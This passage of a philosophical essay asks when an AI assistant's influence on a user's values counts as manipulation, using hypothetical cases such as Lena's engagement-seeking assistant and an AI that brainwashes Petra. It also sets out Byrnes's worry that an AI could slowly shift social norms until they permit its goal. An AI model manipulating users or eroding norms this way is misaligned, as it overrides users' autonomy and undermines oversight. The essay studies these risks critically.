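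Schechter observes that if Elga is right about luck, arguments like Street's have no force. A realist whose reasoning meets her own standards could comfortably accept that she was lucky to evolve with the right values. Many philosophers find Street's argument compelling, so this consequence is a reason to be cautious about Elga's view, though not a refutation of it.

Street's argument is about beliefs, but Schechter thinks that learning where a desire came from can also debunk the desire, making it less rational to have. In one of his examples, a man discovers that he wants to dance like a chicken because an entertainer hypnotised him at a party. In another, a real case, Elga realised that he probably preferred a certain shaving cream because his university had put a can of it in a welcome package for new students. Schechter had attended the same university, and when he read this he realised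 that the same thing had happened to him. He suggests that such discoveries debunk a desire by making it harder to explain how the desire could be fitting, or roughly correct. The welcome package explains why someone likes the shaving cream without giving any reason to think that it shaves well.

If no values are independent of people's attitudes, the assistant can't have led Lena away from such values. On a simple desire-based view, a planted wish gives her a reason just as any other wish does, so the third premise is false even if she knows for certain where the wish came from.

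A shaped value can still be mistaken on a desire-based view. The grounds for reassessment in Elga's talk still apply, because each compares a preference with the facts or with the person's other preferences. Lena may think that working from home will let her sleep, then discover that advice lines are busiest at three in the morning. Or she may want quiet but want much more to be part of a team. More demanding desire-based views tie her reasons to what she would want if she were fully informed, and a wish fails that test if she would lose it after hearing a good description of one winter alone.

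These views help less when a change in values is complete. Sally wakes up with a killer's values, and if they fit together perfectly and rest on no false beliefs, she makes no mistake by her own standards. Someone who thinks that values depend on attitudes can say that the old Sally would have been horrified and that the rest of us still are. A realist can add that Sally is wrong about the value of her neighbour's life. But the realist must then answer Street's question of how other people came to be right about it.

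### Acting while in doubt

Lena may finish her enquiries still finding her wish somewhat suspect but without sufficient reason to give it up. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls beliefs in this position grey cases. He argues that learning about an irrelevant influence can give a person a practical reason to do something about her worry even when it doesn't justify abandoning the belief. For Lena, this might mean a few weeks without the assistant or a long talk with her sister.

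Eventually she has to decide, and there are two ways to go wrong. She could obey a planted wish and lose her colleagues, her seniority and a job she would otherwise have loved. Or she could suppress a genuine one and spend ten more years on night shifts. Let $p$ be the probability that the wish is planted, $O$ the cost of obeying it if it is, and $S$ the cost of suppressing it if it isn't. Obeying has the lower expected cost when

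$$(1 - p)S > pO$$

If $p$ is 40%, Lena should leave as long as suppressing a genuine wish would be more than two-thirds as bad for her as obeying a planted one. Leaving can work out well even if the wish was planted, so $O$ has to be an average that includes those cases.

The harm that a wrong decision could do matters as much as the probability of manipulation. Someone who wants to get away from a violent partner shouldn't wait to find out whether a friend planted the idea, because she could die if the wish is genuine and she suppresses it. But someone who suddenly wants to transfer her savings to a man she met online last month should wait, even if the wish is probably her own.

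A third option is often available. Lena might take three months' unpaid leave as a trial, doing telephone work from home and keeping the assistant switched off. The table uses an assumed 40% chance that the wish is planted, with $O$ at 10 and $S$ at 6 on an arbitrary scale. The trial itself subtracts 1, and afterwards she has an 80% chance of choosing correctly.

| Option | Cost if planted | Cost if genuine | Expected cost |
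|---|---|---|---|
| Resign now | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Stay for good | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Three-month trial, then decide | 3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

On these numbers, resigning and staying are almost equally good, so arguing further about the 40% would gain her little. The trial is clearly better than either. It would stop being worthwhile if she learned nothing from it, or if its disadvantages came to more than about 2.1, for instance because the advice line would fill its vacancy before she could return.

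Delay helps only if Lena stops talking to the assistant while she waits, since otherwise it has three more months to influence her. She also needs to set a date for the decision, or the manager can keep her on the ward indefinitely just by raising new doubts. A trial is also less reversible than it looks if she loses the means to return. While it lasts, she should keep her nursing registration up to date and go on having lunch with her friends from the ward, even in weeks when she doesn't feel like it.

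## Which changes of value are legitimate

Lena can't object to the assistant merely because it changed what she wants, since the music teacher changed what her pupil wanted too. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions also deliberately change people's preferences. Schools try to instil fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Anyone who objects to the assistant but not to the teacher needs a criterion that distinguishes the two.

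Three cases are useful tests for such a criterion:

- Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts with a friend, and comes to love jazz.
- An AI system brainwashes Petra into deeply wanting as many paperclips as possible. She makes clever plans to produce them and is delighted with her new purpose.
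- Omar eats pork and has never thought much about pigs. An assistant has 300 true facts about pig farming. It shows him 30 of them, in the order that it predicts will make him care most about pigs.

Daniel's case comes from *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 sequence of posts by the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann. Petra's is based on one in Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omar's case develops a worry that Max Harms, who also works on AI safety, raised in the comments on that post. A good criterion should accept Daniel's change and reject Petra's. People can reasonably disagree about Omar's, but a criterion should at least help them see what they disagree about.

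There are six main candidates. A change in someone's values is legitimate if:

- she would approve of it, judging by the values she had before it (approval beforehand)
- she approves of it, judging by the values she has after it (approval afterwards)
- it leaves her values close to what they would have been had the influencer done nothing (the inaction baseline)
- it brings her closer to what she would conclude after ideal reflection, with unlimited time and in good circumstances (ideal reflection)
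- the influencer did not choose its influence for its effect on what she would end up wanting (no stake)
- the influence would still have worked if she had known what it was and why the influencer chose it (disclosure)

### Approval before and after the change

Asking whether someone would have approved of a change beforehand gives the right answers about Daniel, who sought out his new taste, and Petra, who would have avoided hers. Omar's answer depends on how someone describes the process to him. He might agree to learn the truth about pig farming but refuse to let a machine pick the facts that would move him most, even though both descriptions are accurate accounts of the same afternoon.

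It is also unclear why a person's old values should decide whether a change is legitimate. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post hosted by Cardiff University, raises this puzzle about parenthood. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can weigh staying dry against having her hands free, because she will value both on the walk much as she does now. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect the child to change what she values, so she has to choose between using her present values and her later ones. Old values can also be bad. A man who despises his new neighbours might refuse their dinner invitation if he knew he would come home liking them, but that change wouldn't wrong him.

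Byrnes is more worried about gradual change. Suppose a woman approves of any change that moves her by no more than 5 points on a 100-point scale. An influencer that moves her 5 points a month will have moved her 60 points after a year, with her approval at every step, even if she would have rejected the full change at the start. Byrnes fears that an AI system motivated both to bring about some outcome and to respect social norms could slowly shift the norms until they permitted the outcome.

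One commenter on his post suggests asking whether the person trusts the process of change, using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. If $P$ is a person's probability now and $P'$ is her probability later, the principle requires that

$$P(A \mid P'(A) = x) = x$$

If a person learned that tomorrow she would be 80% sure of claim $A$, she should be 80% sure of it now. This principle has exceptions, such as when she expects to forget what she had for lunch or to form opinions while drunk. The commenter calls a process legitimate if it isn't one of these exceptions, and applies the idea to values too. Many people know that they would enjoy heroin and want more, but they don't want to try it because they don't regard that change of mind as a discovery.

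This works well for the test cases. If Daniel learns that he will love jazz after a month of listening, he can treat that as a sign that there is something in it to love. Petra would learn nothing about the worth of paperclips from hearing that brainwashing will make her love them. Omar should give some weight to the opinion he would have after seeing the 30 facts, because they are true, but less than if someone had drawn them at random from the 300. The commenter admits that this names the difference without explaining it, and expects the full explanation to be as complicated as human values.

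Approval afterwards fails as a test of legitimacy because Petra is very happy that someone brainwashed her, so Byrnes thinks people should ideally judge an influence in advance. But another commenter describes a version of the test from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, that avoids this problem. An AI system considers every action it could take and the person who would eventually result from each. It takes an action only if those possible future people, taken together, like it. Only some of the possible Petras love paperclips. Most of the others could ask an honest AI what the paperclip lovers' future looks like, and they would hate it.

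In Omar's case, the average future depends heavily on how the system counts its options. Suppose the 30 facts would raise his concern for pigs by one unit. If the system gives equal weight to showing him the facts and to saying nothing, the average future Omar cares half a unit more. If it instead counts nine ways of presenting the facts and one way of saying nothing, and weights all ten equally, he cares 0.9 units more. The commenter acknowledges that the result depends on such weights. Somebody has to choose them, and it is hard to see how without already having a view about which futures result from manipulation.

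### What the person would otherwise have wanted

In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Harms proposed a stopgap for AI systems that should let people correct them. The proposal penalises the system for any difference between the values a person is likely to have if it acts and those she is likely to have if it does nothing. This rules out brainwashing Petra. If we apply it to Daniel's friend, it also penalises her for taking him to concerts. Harms conceded that it would even discourage a system from talking about the history of philosophy.

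Byrnes thinks the stopgap is worse than that, because a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replies by distinguishing final values from plans. If an AI tells him that a shop has closed, he will stop wanting to go there, but only because going was a means to something else. He once planned to drive home through a small town, learned that an accident had closed the road, and took a detour, but his final values stayed the same. The stopgap allows an AI to tell him about the shop or the road, but not to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

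Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection. He still can't use the stopgap in his own work on AI systems that learn somewhat as brains do, because he has no good idea how to give such a system a goal that abstract.

Most ordinary advice is legitimate under this distinction, but applying it requires knowing well what each person already values. If Omar has always objected to animal suffering and simply didn't know that pigs suffer on farms, the 30 facts change only what he plans to eat. If he has never cared about animals, the same facts in the same order change a final value. Lena's plans changed when she learned that advice lines hire experienced nurses. If six months of warm replies also led her to enjoy an empty flat for its own sake, her final values changed too.

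The inaction baseline also preserves whatever would have happened anyway, including the effects of other people's manipulation. If an advertiser was about to make a teenager despise his own face, an AI system that kept the teenager close to the baseline would have to let the advertiser succeed.

Ideal reflection replaces that baseline with the conclusions a person would reach if she had endless time to think. An influence counts as counsel if it moves her towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moves her away from them. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that such conclusions are well defined. A person might go mad if she thought for an infinitely long time. Reflection might not lead everyone to true beliefs, and we might dislike the conclusions it led to. A system that aimed at those conclusions might also resist correction by the people who exist now.

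Another problem is that this criterion takes into account only the values a person ends up with, not how they acquired them. If Omar would care about pigs after enough thought, then by this criterion the calculated selection of facts was legitimate, and so would be hypnosis or a drug that had the same result. The criterion may also not settle Daniel's case, since an ideally reflective person could probably love jazz or be indifferent to it.

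### Influencers without a stake

On the no-stake criterion, an AI system may give people relevant information as long as it doesn't steer them towards wanting anything in particular. Byrnes bases his version on Alex Flint's definition of optimisation. The criterion handles Omar's case better than the others do because it identifies what many people would object to, which is that the assistant chose the facts for their effect on him. If the assistant had chosen them because they answered his questions, he could have come to care about pigs just as much without anything having gone wrong.

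Byrnes agrees that this fits people's intuitions and has a lot in its favour, but rejects it because he wants future AI systems to help people understand difficult new ideas, especially about the risks of AI. He doesn't think an AI could explain something unfamiliar without caring whether the listener understood it. A good explainer notices where someone is confused and tries another approach. An AI that did this would be optimising its explanation to change the listener's beliefs, and her beliefs affect her desires.

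The best reply in the comments is that an explainer can try to make people understand an argument without trying to make them agree with it. Such a system would keep explaining until people fully understood the argument, but if they then dismissed it out of prejudice, it wouldn't try to get around the prejudice. Another commenter would let systems influence beliefs only on the questions people ask them, and the systems wouldn't consider what people might do as a result. If a system identified a wider concern, it could leave a note openly explaining it.

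These replies make the criterion much more practical, but the explainer could still be wrong. Another commenter observes that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand, and may feel just as well informed as an expert does. But someone who really understands a subject can state the case on both sides. By that standard, the assistant failed Omar if the other 270 facts included anything a farmer would want to mention.

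But Lena's assistant might pass the no-stake criterion if it were applied literally, because the assistant had a stake in conversation time but not in solitude itself. A better criterion would rule out any influence chosen because the influencer would benefit from changing the person.

### Influence that survives disclosure

Daniel can know everything about how he came to love jazz and still love it. Petra's case is harder than it looks. She would have left the room if the AI had explained its method beforehand, but if it explains now, she will probably thank it and return to her paperclips. The criterion must therefore require disclosure before or during the influence, when the person can still act on what she learns.

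Even then, people can know about an influence and still be moved by it, as the experiments on personalised advice and warning labels suggest. If Omar learned how the assistant had chosen his 30 facts and still cared about pigs, that could mean the facts were good reasons, or only that he didn't know how to correct for the selection.

Some harmless influences fail the disclosure criterion because they work less well once people know about them. A novelist who wants readers to pity a cruel landlord may show him as a frightened child in chapter two. Fewer readers would pity him if a footnote explained why the scene was there. It seems better to ask whether readers would object to learning about the technique than whether it would still work, but this turns the criterion into a kind of advance approval.

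| Criterion | Daniel and jazz | Petra and paperclips | Omar and the 30 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Legitimate | Not legitimate | Depends on how someone describes the process |
| Approval afterwards | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate, if he is glad of it |
| Inaction baseline | Not legitimate, if his friend caused the change | Not legitimate | Not legitimate, if a final value changed |
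| Ideal reflection | Possibly no answer | Not legitimate | Legitimate, if more thought would make him care |
| No stake | Legitimate, unless his friend set out to convert him | Not legitimate | Not legitimate |
| Disclosure | Legitimate | Not legitimate, if disclosure comes first | Unclear |

### Legitimacy as a matter of procedure

Ammann looks at how a value changes to decide whether the change is legitimate. When someone's values change, so do the standards by which she would judge the result, and it is unclear whose standards should count. But people can still judge how the change came about. Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions, so a fair election can be legitimate even if voters choose a terrible government.

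Ammann compares Daniel with Elsa, who joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members, and Elsa comes to love jazz. The two end up with the same taste, so anyone who objects only to Elsa's change must object to the process. Ammann suggests that what matters most is how far a person directs the process herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult exploited Elsa's weaknesses to keep her from doing so.

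Finley's case falls between these two. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system began recommending jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley was obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations. Ammann thinks this change is only partly legitimate. She presents self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete theory.

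Lena's position is much like Finley's. She could have deleted the app on any evening, which counts in favour of legitimacy, but only if she knew that something was changing. Ammann's criterion therefore needs a condition about awareness. That condition would have to specify how much a person must notice, just as the hidden-influence account of manipulation must. The criterion may also be too strict about changes that nobody can stop halfway. Having a child transforms many parents' values, and they can't pause the process to reconsider, but few people would call the result illegitimate.

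In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann argues that AI developers have a duty to ensure that their systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument has three premises: values are malleable, which she defends in *Premise one* (2023); some changes of value are legitimate and others are not; and AI systems increasingly affect how people's values develop. The duty not to prevent legitimate change is easy to overlook. A music service that gave Daniel only the rock he already liked would respect his existing taste but might ensure that he never acquired another. The inaction baseline doesn't reliably prevent this, because a system can leave someone's values unchanged by withholding whatever would have changed them. If Daniel would not have heard jazz anyway, the penalty is zero.

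Kanwal and Tran set out a longer list of conditions. Preferences should develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed by people on reflection, based on good evidence, limited to protect people from manipulation, and empowering to them. This list captures more of what people care about than any single criterion does. But it can't define manipulation, because protection from manipulation is one of its conditions, and it doesn't settle what to do when the conditions conflict. For example, good evidence about night work might make Lena's preferences less coherent.

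### Why there may be no exact line

Byrnes thinks legitimate changes of value are so hard to distinguish from manipulation because people's intuitive idea of manipulation depends on an incoherent picture of free will.

When someone reaches for a cup of coffee, an observer can't predict each movement of her arm but can predict that she will end up drinking. According to Byrnes, people attribute this mixture of surprise and predictability to an imagined self inside her, which acts on wants that have no earlier cause. When they discover an earlier cause, the self seems to have done less. For example, someone who learns that her empty stomach is releasing a hunger hormone may feel slightly like a puppet.

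On this picture, an action is manipulated when it traces back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, Bob's will is the true source of the action and Ahmed is his instrument. But real desires always have earlier causes, so tracing an action back never leads to a will that was its first cause. Byrnes adds that the better someone can predict a person, the less sense the picture makes. An AI system that could predict Lena in detail might regard a sound argument, a compliment and a bad night's sleep all as inputs with known effects.

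Byrnes thinks people also call an influence counsel or inspiration when they approve of it and manipulation when they don't, which is why Dale Carnegie's book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI system that had learned the concept from people might excuse its own influence in the same way. He concludes that manipulation probably has no "true name", meaning a definition precise enough to remain reliable when a powerful system is looking for ways around it.

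Byrnes considers several other technical proposals and rejects them as well:

- One defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. Petra still qualifies after her brainwashing, because her plans for making paperclips are clever.
- Another limits an AI system's impact on the world. This can't separate counsel from manipulation, since both can change a person's goals.
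- A third hopes that a system which learns to protect its own power will learn to protect people's. But a system that wants paperclips only has to keep wanting them, while people are still finding out what they want.

Jacob Cannell, who proposed using empowerment in this way, replies that empowering people is different from not manipulating them. An AI might sometimes find that manipulation is the best way to increase someone's long-term options, and parents face much the same choice with their children.

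Several commenters reject the claim about free will. One points out that deception doesn't require an uncaused self. One party only has to have preferences and say something false or partial that predictably misleads another into furthering them. This describes Bob and his button well, but it doesn't cover Petra, because once the AI has changed what she ultimately wants, she needs no false beliefs to act as she does.

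Deery and Nahmias offer a stronger reply. They define the causal source of an action as the cause with the most invariant relation to it, and that cause can have causes of its own. If this is right, people can sensibly ask whether Ahmed's action came mainly from Bob without believing in an uncaused will. Reliability and stability can still favour different causes, so their definition isn't exact either, but it shows that the ordinary idea might be vague without being incoherent.

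Another commenter argues that an exact definition of manipulation probably exists, though nobody has found it. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the mind would never finish anything complicated. So any such mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes answers that human minds don't consist of separate modules. Someone drying a wool sweater for an evening out keeps the evening in mind, so they don't shrink the sweater on high heat. The commenter responds that people do get absorbed in subgoals and forget what they were for. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a solution exists. A rule that protects a mind's parts from one another also might not suit two people who are entitled to change each other's minds.

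Byrnes's argument matters most for someone who wants an AI system to apply a definition without human judgement, and less if people can judge hard cases as they arise. Evening doesn't turn into night at an exact minute, but Lena's hospital still has to decide when night pay begins. Lawmakers and companies can make similar decisions about what counts as manipulation, as long as people can review those decisions.

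### Rules without an agreed theory

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulative AI systems. The prohibition has four elements:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
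- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The third element is an inaction baseline applied to a decision instead of a value. The Act also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, so a regulator might be able to use a randomised comparison of users without proving anything about Lena herself. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, persuasion remains lawful if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to assess it. This test resembles the disclosure criterion. According to the guidelines, a system can also learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to, as Lena's assistant may well have done.

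The Act would still probably not help Lena. A regulator would have to show that the assistant's warmth was a manipulative technique and that it impaired her ability to make an informed decision, even though she knew the relevant facts about night shifts and pay. The regulator would also have to show significant harm. The Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, which fits cases of slow influence, but if Lena sleeps better and enjoys her new job, there may be no harm to find. The prohibition applies to decisions, so a change in someone's values matters only once it leads to a harmful decision.

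Cass Sunstein's 2025 proposal for a right against manipulation would be broader, extending to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, social pressure and "sludge" (deliberate friction that discourages people from doing something), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. In earlier work he warned that a general legal ban could be vague and cover too much. He recommended starting with particular practices that resemble theft because they take something from people without their informed consent. This test depends on whether people agreed beforehand. It might cover an app that holds people's attention by making them feel guilty about leaving. The test fits Lena's career less well, because the company took her evenings but not her job.

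The right to mental integrity Thomas Douglas discusses could apply more directly to changed motives. It protects the mind as a right to bodily integrity protects the body, and consent matters to both. Lena agreed to the conversations but not to being changed by them. But nobody asks a friend's permission before making her laugh at her own ambitions, so the right needs some way to tell interference from ordinary influence. It could use one of the six criteria, though each has its difficulties.

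In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, Anthropic thinks something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude for the reasons they return to a trusted friend, not out of compulsion, and accepts reliance that they would endorse on reflection.

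These instructions would cover much of what may have happened to Lena, since they address excessive engagement as well as false claims. The disclosure test is less useful if the assistant doesn't know that its warmth follows a pattern, because it can't feel uncomfortable about disclosing something it hasn't noticed. Lena would also probably endorse her reliance on the assistant if anyone asked her now, but it may already have influenced her answer.

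The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on the no-stake criterion. The assistant must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, or emphasising some facts and leaving out others. That rule would apply to Omar's 30 facts if the assistant chose them to serve its own agenda. Lena's assistant may have had no such agenda. But in October 2025 OpenAI added a separate instruction to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation. Remarks that made company sound tiring would breach that instruction, regardless of their cause or how Lena felt about them.

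Both companies' documents mainly guide what a model does in a conversation. A reviewer who read Lena's conversations one evening at a time might find nothing wrong with any single reply. The influence could lie in which replies the assistant's makers kept over months of tuning. The reviewer would need to see what the makers measured and discarded to find it.
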